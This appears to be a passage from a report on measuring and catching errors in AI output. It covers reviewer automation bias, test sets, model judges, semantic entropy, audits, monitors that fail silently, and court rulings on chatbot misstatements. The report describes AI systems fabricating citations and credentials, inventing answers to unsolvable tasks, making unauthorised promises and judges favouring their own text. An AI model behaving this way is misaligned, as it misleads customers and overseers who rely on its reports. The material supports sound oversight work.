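An AI that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks is worth using if the average escaped error wastes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03).

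The break-even time is 6.8 ÷ 0.139, or about 49 minutes, for the consultants who had only GPT-4, and 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, for those who also had the guide. The AI was therefore worth using on the brand task only if discovering and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Investing in the wrong brand would almost certainly cost more than that.

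To use this measure, a company has to check finished work done with and without the AI, and the person checking shouldn't know which is which. Counting only the errors made with AI would overstate how many errors the AI causes, since 15.5% of the consultants without it were also wrong.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Having reviewers write down their own answer first can reduce the influence of a wrong one. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study did this, and they seldom followed the errors planted in the AI's scores. When the AI's score was a planted error, they changed their own score 21% of the time, and 17% of those changes moved towards the error, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

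The experts changed their scores about as rarely when the AI was right, at 17%, so answering first may also make people ignore good advice. Overall, their scores still moved somewhat closer to the reference scores. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first and no group that simply scored the videos twice, so we can't tell from it how much of the experts' independence came from answering first.

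Medical researchers use the same order to measure automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted the cases in which someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses this measure too. A company could record both answers to see whether its reviewers give up correct ones.

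How people behave without instructions also provides some evidence. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people using a chatbot that researchers had given plausible false information. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying a response. Careful people may simply do both, so this doesn't prove that the order matters.

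Reviewers who work out their own answer before reading the model's draft can save a lot of time by checking only the one or two facts that matter most, instead of redoing the whole job. For example, before opening a drafted reply about a return, the shop's employee can look up the purchase date and work out the deadline, which takes perhaps a minute.

The AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, leaving the person to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, reports an overall benefit but also more false negatives (missed cases of the condition). A company that tries this should measure how many problems its reviewers miss as well as total accuracy.

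### Showing the source passage

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many reported checking AI answers against something else, such as other online resources. A survey can't show how often they really check or how many errors they find.

The best evidence on what to show reviewers comes from Australia's national science agency. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the detail, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

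The group given the paragraphs judged about as accurately as the group given the full article, and faster. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. The prompt had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations often supported wrong answers. A more neutral explanation might do less harm, but this result is a good reason not to treat a model's justification of its own answer as a check.

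Short passages can also fail, because the software may not select the paragraph with the exception that makes an answer wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the whole source for more complex answers. For returns, the shop could show the sentence with the 60-day limit next to the draft and link to the full policy for unusual cases such as sale items. Showing the right passage shortens the search for an error, which is the change that helps most in Lijo's model.

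### Planting known errors

A company can measure its own reviewers by adding a few known errors to the work they check, as Dong and colleagues did. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for scientific work in which the reviewer establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces a single known error. The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it improves human review.

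The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. If they catch 44% of the planted errors and find 11 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 11 ÷ 0.44 = 25 real errors, of which 14 escaped. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planting mostly swapped digits would greatly overstate how well reviewers notice missing filters, so the company should copy mistakes it has made before. It also needs to plant enough errors, because catching 9 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 23% to 68%.

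Planted errors measure reviewers' attention more reliably than they improve it. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three correct ones, which made no meaningful difference to how many later errors they caught. But nobody told the participants about the early errors, so a company that shows reviewers what they missed might get a better result. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work goes out.

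### Choosing reviewers who know the subject

Domain knowledge seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In those four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, and three similar studies found only weak evidence of bias. Several of the studies that found bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly.

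The consultants are an important exception, since they were doing familiar work and their bonuses depended partly on how well they did it. An expert in a field may still not know the particular fact that is wrong, as the biology video showed. A company should therefore match reviewers to the errors it expects. Almost anyone can check a deadline against the returns policy, but checking a revenue figure takes someone who knows which orders count.

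Sceptical reviewers may also catch more errors, although Beck and colleagues found that they rejected more correct figures too. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only mark suspected errors and another correct them. They didn't test this, but it would remove the extra effort that discouraged their participants from rejecting a wrong figure.

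## Automated tests, model judges and live monitoring

Reviewers miss many errors even when they look for them, and few companies can have people read 50,000 answers a month. Software can check every answer, but each automated method detects only some kinds of error, so a company needs to know which kinds each method misses.

### A test set of real requests

The company first checks the system before launch. It collects real requests, has its own experts agree on what a good answer to each must contain, and runs all the requests through the system. It repeats the run after every change to the model, the instructions, the documents or the tools, since any of these changes can make previously correct answers wrong.

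*BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that the analytics firm Merkle built for agents that query company databases. Its 150 questions came from the live systems of two clients, one in finance and one in retail. Each question comes with an expert's query and its result. Another 20 requests call for a refusal because the data can't answer them or because they would delete or damage something, and the agent refused all 20.

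Every test set should include requests with no good answer, because agents often invent one. *AlphaEval* (2026) gave agents purchasing problems with contradictory conditions, and most responses offered a made-up "best effort" solution instead of reporting that no solution existed.

The agreed answers can be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports such errors in widely used public tests of database questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) gives examples, such as a question about discontinued products for a database that doesn't record which products are discontinued. In other cases the correct result is an empty table, so any query that returns nothing gets full marks. Agreed answers also go out of date. After the electronics shop extended its return period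 to 60 days, any test that still expected "30 days" would have marked correct answers wrong.

Grading is harder than it looks, even for figures. Three of Merkle's data specialists judged the agent's 150 results and, by majority vote, accepted 92 and rejected 58. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, show how three automatic methods graded the same results:

| Grading method | Good results passed, of 92 | Bad results caught, of 58 |
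|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the expert's result | 24 | 58 |
| Model judge alone | 91 | 34 |
| Model matches up the columns, then code compares the values | 75 | 54 |

Exact matching rejects a correct table if a column is called "revenue" instead of "total_revenue", or if the agent rounded $1,234,567.89 to the nearest dollar. The combined method avoids most of these false alarms and still catches nearly all the bad results. Merkle's staff designed it, so they have an interest in its success. Its lead over the judge in overall agreement with the experts could be due to chance, but the difference in bad results caught is much clearer. By default, the code accepts differences of up to 1%, so it would have passed the Thumbtack agent's revenue total, which was within 0.3% of the expected figure but came from the wrong table.

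A test set also covers only the situations its writers thought of. In one of Wu's incidents, 12 tests passed because their sample text used a heading format that the real program never produced. Meanwhile, users were receiving three messages instead of four.

### Fixed rules for known mistakes

A fixed rule is a check that ordinary code applies to every answer. The shop's code can add 60 days to the purchase date and block any reply that gives a different deadline. This would stop the 2 November error every time and cost almost nothing to run, but it would not catch a reply that wrongly excludes sale items.

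Rules are therefore much better at preventing a repeat than at preventing the first mistake, as Wu's audit of 15 incidents showed. They also have to cover the whole system. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu then began to scan the entire codebase for known mistakes. None of the mistakes covered by a scan had recurred by the end of the study, although it lasted only eight weeks.

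### Checking an answer claim by claim

Longer answers need a check on their content. The usual method has three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, the software finds the relevant passage or record.
3. A model decides whether that evidence supports the claim.

A reply about the headphones might contain three claims: the customer bought them on 3 October, the shop allows 60 days, and the last day is 2 December. Checking each claim separately makes it harder to miss a false one when the other two are true.

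Serrao and colleagues count an answer as faithful if the data support at least 80% of its claims, so a report with ten claims can pass with two false ones. For customer replies, it would be safer to reject any answer with an unsupported date, amount or condition.

Claim checking can't detect a wrong source. If the software retrieves the old 30-day policy, that policy fully supports the claim that the return period ended on 2 November. The check also misses anything the answer leaves out, and it can miss contradictions between claims. *AlphaEval* describes financial reports that put a market's size at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. If each figure came from a different source, both claims would pass. A separate check has to compare the claims with one another.

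### Repeat sampling and its blind spot

When there is no source to check against, software can repeat a question automatically, as users can by hand, to see whether the model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. Their method groups answers by meaning, so "March 2014" and "the third month of 2014" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

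entropy = −Σ *x* ln *x*

where *x* is the share of answers in each group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. These are the values for ten answers about when a supplier registered for VAT:

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All give the same date | 0 |
| Eight give one date and two another | 0.50 |
| Five, three and two give different dates | 1.03 |
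| All give different dates | 2.30 |

When entropy is high, the software can withhold the answer or send it to an employee. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If it reads the old returns policy every time, all ten answers will be 2 November, and the entropy will be 0. The same happens when a model always treats "next month" as the next calendar month, or always leaves the same filter out of a query. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, not systematic ones.

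*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this problem. It also groups answers by meaning, but it measures confidence from the raw scores that the model assigns to words before converting them into probabilities. Those scores can reveal some uncertainty even when all the answers agree. However, many hosted models don't provide them, and a model given an outdated policy may have good reason to be confident in an outdated answer. Repeat sampling is therefore much more useful for facts that the model has to recall than for answers based on company documents.

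### How well model judges agree with experts

A model judge can assess qualities that are hard to capture in a rule, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question. But a judge can be lenient. In Merkle's test, the judge passed 24 of the 58 bad results, even though it had the expert's result to compare with the agent's. A company relying on this judge would have reported that 23% of the results were bad, when the experts had rejected 39%.

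The judge agreed with the experts in 83% of cases, but a judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell when a response contained an inaccurate description. That judge matched the authors' own labels on 102 of 105 responses, but only because it labelled every response accurate, so it missed all three inaccuracies.

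Percent agreement can also make an informative judge look useless. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave the top mark for fluency to 86% of 1,600 summaries, so a judge that always gave the top mark would have agreed with them on 86%. The model Gemma 3 agreed on only 13%, mostly because it marked more harshly, but its scores still tended to be somewhat higher for the summaries the experts preferred.

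Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that labelled every response accurate scores 0, despite agreeing 97% of the time. Merkle's judge scores 0.62, and the combined method scores 0.72.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges on three public tests. On one of them, the best judge agreed with people in 85% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for gaps like this, can't be the whole reason, because 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.70 with two equally common verdicts. The 85% also leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

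A good public score doesn't show that a judge will suit a company's own task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th among the judges on one test and 20th on another. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated a test, but when it compared two answers, it chose the one in a particular position about 69% of the time. The researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such bias.

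Model judges also tend to favour their own writing, according to research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). A judge from a different developer may help but may not remove the preference, because judges also seem to favour familiar text that they didn't write.

On some tasks, model judges do about as well as experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to score proposed scientific formulas on three qualities. The judges agreed with the combined verdicts of five experts (kappas of 0.77 to 0.84) about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

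Judging is harder for a model that has no correct answer to compare against. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers, for example by changing a number in the summary so that it contradicted a table. Two models reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. When prompted to compare figures, tables and text, they found 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the papers' figures described those figures anyway. Both models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are out of date, but users can easily copy the instruction to compare specific parts of a document.

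### Correcting a judge's count

A company that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct the total, even though it can't tell which verdicts are mistaken. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the shop's answers as bad. The calculation needs three figures:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Share of all answers that the judge flags | 10% |
| *t* | Share of bad answers that it catches | 80% |
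| *s* | Share of good answers that it passes | 95% |

If *p* is the true share of bad answers, the judge flags a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share 1 − *s* of the good ones:

*f* = *t* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*t* + *s* − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are bad. The judge catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 good ones, for 100 flagged answers in total. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of correct answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

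This judge's uncorrected count overstates the error rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. If 40% of the answers were bad, the judge would flag only 35%. A company that improved a poor system would therefore see less progress than it had made.

To find *t* and *s*, people have to grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Suppose they grade 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge grades another 1,000. Lee and colleagues' basic uncertainty formula then gives a plausible range of about 1% to 13% for the true error rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from *s*, because a small mistake in estimating the false-alarm rate affects all the good answers. Grading 400 good answers instead of 100 would narrow the range to about 3% to 10%.

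The shop could get the same range without a judge by having people grade 200 randomly chosen answers. When errors are rare, this is often a better use of their time. A judge is more useful when it is accurate and errors are common. If 40% of answers were bad and the judge correctly graded 95% of the good answers and 95% of the bad ones, its corrected estimate would be accurate to about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the 200 answers graded by people.

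The correction can give a negative number. If the judge flagged only 4% of the shop's answers, the formula would give −1.3%, because the judge should wrongly flag almost 5% of them even if all were good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable for a chart, but a zero doesn't mean that the system makes no errors.

A company also has to measure *t* and *s* again when it changes the model being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. For the same judge, *t* + *s* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

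### Random and risk-weighted audits

After launch, the most dependable way to estimate the error rate is to have people check a random sample of real answers. A sample can contain no errors even when the system makes some. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *k* random answers are all correct is (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *k*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

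| Random answers checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding one error in 300 answers instead of none raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Merkle's 20 correct refusals support only the claim that its agent fails on fewer than about 14% of such requests.

The limit applies only to the kind of request in the sample. If 30 of the 300 answers concerned warranties, the audit supports "below 1%" for the shop's answers as a whole but only "below 10%" for warranty answers. The limit may not hold next month if the shop changes its model or policy. It also depends on the auditors noticing every error. If they catch only 44%, as the teaching experts did with planted errors, finding no errors in 300 answers supports only "below 2.3%".

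Because a wrong refund usually costs more than a wrong answer about opening hours, the shop can check a larger share of refunds than of other answers. To estimate the overall error rate, it then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all answers. Suppose refunds make up 10% of the answers, and the auditors check 150 refunds and 150 other answers. They find 15 wrong refunds (10%) and 3 other errors (2%). The sample contains 6% errors, but the estimated rate across all answers is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The auditors still have to choose cases at random within each group, because they can't calculate the group's error rate from cases picked for looking suspicious.

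### Complaints, corrections and handovers

Complaints are free to collect, but they reveal only a fraction of failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those failures and a clear sign in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company watching only for complaints and corrections would catch 12% of failures.

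That figure is probably too pessimistic for customer service. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object to the reply. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. The final labels are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them read short lists of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", instead of the conversations. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures would still have been hard to see.

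The number of complaints also depends on how skilled the users are. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the least skilled AI users said nothing about 85.6% of failures, compared with 22.1% for the most skilled. A company that trains its staff to use an assistant may therefore receive more complaints even though the assistant hasn't got worse. Comparing complaints with random audits would show whether the error rate has changed.

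Corrections by employees are more informative than ratings. If staff edit drafted replies before sending them, software can compare the two versions, count changes to dates, amounts and conditions, and ignore changes to the greeting. Such counts helped explain one incident Pandey describes, in which a system under heavy load skipped some of its data. Engineers could detect the problem only by comparing the times when the system was slow with measures such as how often people overrode its decisions.

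Handovers to a human are also worth checking regularly. The employee who takes over can record in a few seconds whether the agent had already given a wrong answer. But an agent that gives wrong answers confidently may never hand the customer over, so a falling handover rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that it no longer hands over conversations it can't handle. Auditing conversations without a handover can show which is happening.

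### Planting faults to test the alarms

A check that never raises an alarm may be broken. Wu discovered that 67 automated checks had been doing nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for their code under one label, but the code was stored under another. Each time, the program ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass because there was no error.

Wu found the problem by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to detect. The check still passed. Wu now requires this kind of test for every new check. In the shop, the procedure could go like this:

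1. In a copy of the live system, change the return period in one stored policy to 90 days.
2. Ask about a return and confirm that the model repeats the wrong period.
3. Confirm that the check rejects the answer and that the alert reaches the person responsible.
4. Restore the policy and confirm that the check passes again.

The third step has to cover the alert's whole route. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked one, another program only wrote a warning in a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system was working. Wu now sends such alerts through a channel that doesn't depend on the failed system.

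Model-based monitors need the same treatment. Wu added a model to review the previous day's output, and it found real problems, including a fabrication. It also had two faults, one of which made it report that a complete text had been cut short.

Catching a planted fault shows only that a check can detect that fault. A check that catches a planted "90 days" may fail to catch a missing exception for sale items, so the company should plant a variety of faults based on its own past mistakes.

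### How strong the evidence on "evaluation blindness" is

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names and defines the situation in which a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The definition separates two cases. In the first, a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. In the second, none of the available signals could reveal the failure, so the company needs a new source of information, such as human grading. Adding more automated alerts can fix only the first problem.

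Bajaj's main finding is that 53% of incidents were silent, meaning no alert fired and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The summary refers to 50 real incidents, but Bajaj constructed 14 of them as composites. The 53% is 19 of the remaining 36, which come from sources such as court documents, regulators and the press. Incidents that reach a court are not a random sample, so the figure can't show how common silent failures are in ordinary business use. Five of the 19 belong to a category that is silent by definition, and without that category the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which began operating in 1999 and isn't a language model.

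A second expert classified 20 of the incidents by type and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. But this expert received only the definitions of the types, so the agreement doesn't confirm which incidents were silent. Bajaj discloses that this expert was Pandey, whose work the paper relies on. The reference list also shows a sign of carelessness, an entry with the catalogue number of Wu's study but a different title and different authors.

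Bajaj also proposes a "failure budget", which limits the number of failures per 1,000 requests and counts serious ones more heavily. The limit is 1 for decisions such as granting credit and 5 for customer service. Setting a limit before choosing a model is sensible, but the worked example contains an error. Bajaj reports that two failures in 100,000 credit requests used 50% of the budget, while the paper's formula gives 5%. The stricter limit is also hard to verify, since supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 random audits with no failures.

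The paper repeats a claim from Pandey's study that no standard metric detected more than two of seven types of failure in working systems. The evidence is weaker than the claim suggests, because it is a table of Pandey's own judgements about whether each of five measures would detect each type, not the results of an experiment. All the detections in the table are partial. Accuracy has two, two public tests of AI models have one each, and two measures of how closely a text resembles a reference have none.

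Pandey ran experiments on four of the failure types using artificial data. In one, a simulated recommendation system narrowed its output from 20 categories to 3 while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. Bajaj cites this as empirical evidence that accuracy can miss such a collapse, but Pandey had fixed the accuracy in advance. The simulation therefore shows that accuracy can stay steady while the range of output narrows, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The table also omits a company's own test set, claim checks and random audits, so the claim doesn't show how many of the seven types a business using those methods would miss.

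## Consequences for accuracy, compliance, customers and reputation

A failure that gets past every check does no harm until somebody acts on it, and it often harms someone else before it harms the company. The customer who wrongly believes that the return period ended on 2 November keeps headphones they don't want. The shop keeps the money, and its accounts show no loss. The shop is harmed only if the customer discovers the mistake and demands a refund, goes to court, or buys from someone else next time.

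### Invented sources in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, and a law journal article that doesn't appear to exist. An academic noticed the errors and told a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, who asked about them on 22 August. The department later released the journalist's query.

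A library search would have exposed those three sources. A fourth was harder to catch because the author, journal and year were real and only the title was wrong. According to the query, Deloitte had used this article to support a point about software design, although the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Only somebody who opened it would have noticed the mismatch. Further papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that five days later the journalist pointed out more errors, in the court cases Deloitte had cited.

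Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, its staff had used AI tools for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. A model that completes a citation may have to supply a missing title or page number, an arbitrary detail that it can't reliably infer. The employment department had assessed the risks of AI on this project and approved a tool for analysing computer code, but that approval didn't cover the formatting, which caused the problem.

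Deloitte's staff had training in checking AI output against its sources, and they did review the output. They corrected some errors and missed others.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Paoli (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the firm agreed to a partial refund on a contract worth about US$290,000. Deloitte also had to carry out a second review under its chief risk officer and issue a corrected report in September. That report needed further corrections, and a new version replaced it in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

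If the tools saved four hours of formatting per report, and a consultant's hour is worth A$300, the repayment alone equals about 325 hours of work. Using the tools would therefore save money only if it led to such a repayment less than once in about 80 reports. This estimate leaves out the second review and the time officials spent on the affair.

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since much of the work was an analysis of code. But the department reasonably worried that the errors would undermine the credibility of the rest of the report. A reader who finds an invented book in the footnotes can't easily tell which other parts nobody checked. The body of the report also needed correcting, including its summary of the court case.

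### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer concerned a small claim against Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, as stated on a page that the chatbot's reply linked to.

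*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes what happened after the airline's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about a refund. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused to pay. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. By then the wrong answer had existed for almost three months, possibly longer, and a customer had to point it out.

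To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance cost them money. Air Canada raised three defences.

Air Canada's first argument, which has become famous, was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may never have put it that way. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

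Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't supply a copy, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. Rivers never had to decide whether well-written terms could protect a company.

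He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older, scripted one rather than a language model. Rivers's reasoning applies to both, since it depends on whose website the answer appeared on. A careful company could still have a defence, because negligence is one of the five points. Air Canada offered no evidence of precautions. A company with a test set, random audits and a record of its corrections would have some evidence of care.

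### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Precautions help less under laws that don't require negligence. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors who appear on television as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. In April 2025, somebody asked the clinic's chatbot three times about the doctors' qualifications. It answered that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and offered an appointment each time. Neither doctor had a specialist qualification, and the last two specialist titles don't exist.

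According to the clinic, its contractor had given the chatbot only the clinic's own web pages and standard answers, none of which contained these claims. The chatbot therefore fabricated them despite having accurate documents.

The association sent a warning letter a week after the conversation. The clinic immediately switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a specialist doctor. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims or to pay the association's costs of €260. It then lost in court on every point and has to pay the €260 and the costs of the case. It could be fined up to €250,000 for any repetition.

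The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the clinic's own conduct. The judges replied that the clinic had set the chatbot's limits, and that fixing it quickly proved the clinic had enough control over it. A company can't sensibly avoid making such repairs, so it has to find the problem before a consumer association does. The judges thought the clinic could easily have found it, because people considering cosmetic surgery were bound to ask about qualifications.

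The clinic also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The judges rejected this too, holding that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They cited no study, but the experiments on automation bias are consistent with their view. They also thought the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted it. This reason was weaker, since a clinic might install one simply because it costs less than a receptionist.

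The judges left open whether a company is also responsible for a false statement that the user provoked with a leading question. A sycophantic model may confirm the customer's assumption in a question like "I know Dr. Rick is a specialist, so how many operations has he done?" The ruling wasn't final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

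The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts could well follow the Canadian ruling, Moffatt, although they know of no reported case there.

A false statement can also harm somebody who never used the system. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public claim that a German association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, in LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich held a search engine's operator directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI-written overviews.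 The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the operator couldn't rely on the legal protections for search results. If the shop's assistant tells customers that a rival's headphones catch fire, the rival may have a similar legal claim.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and its answer included a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the system repeated that the campus was real. Sixth Tone reported that it later promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts require proof of fault in such cases, and that the system's promise didn't count as a promise by its provider.

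Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that an AI system isn't a legal person. The outcomes differed largely because of the subjects the systems' answers covered. Moffatt relied on Air Canada's website for the airline's own refund rules. Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about a university that its provider didn't run, and he had evidence against its answer before its output included any promise to him. A chatbot that answers questions about the business using it looks much more like Air Canada's.

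### Duties beyond customer statements

Other laws apply to what a company records and decides about people. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Suppose an agent summarizes a call and wrongly notes that a customer has missed a payment. The note looks like any other entry, so nobody corrects it, and an employee later refuses the customer credit because of it. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

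Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex in hiring, and it has no exception for decisions made by software. An employer can't answer a complaint by showing that the model gave a plausible reason for each rejection if changing the applicant's name would have changed the result. Selection-rate ratios and paired tests would let the employer detect the problem before anyone complains.

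Financial firms often have to explain their decisions as well as make them properly. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. The risk-scoring system that Pandey described, which flagged the right cases but wrongly gave geography as the reason, would have produced false reasons for correct refusals. Firms must also give customers certain information at certain times, such as the notices that Regulation E requires, and an agent can omit a notice without changing any record.

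### Dates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows it taking effect in stages until August 2028:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and rules on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that supply general-purpose models |
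| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
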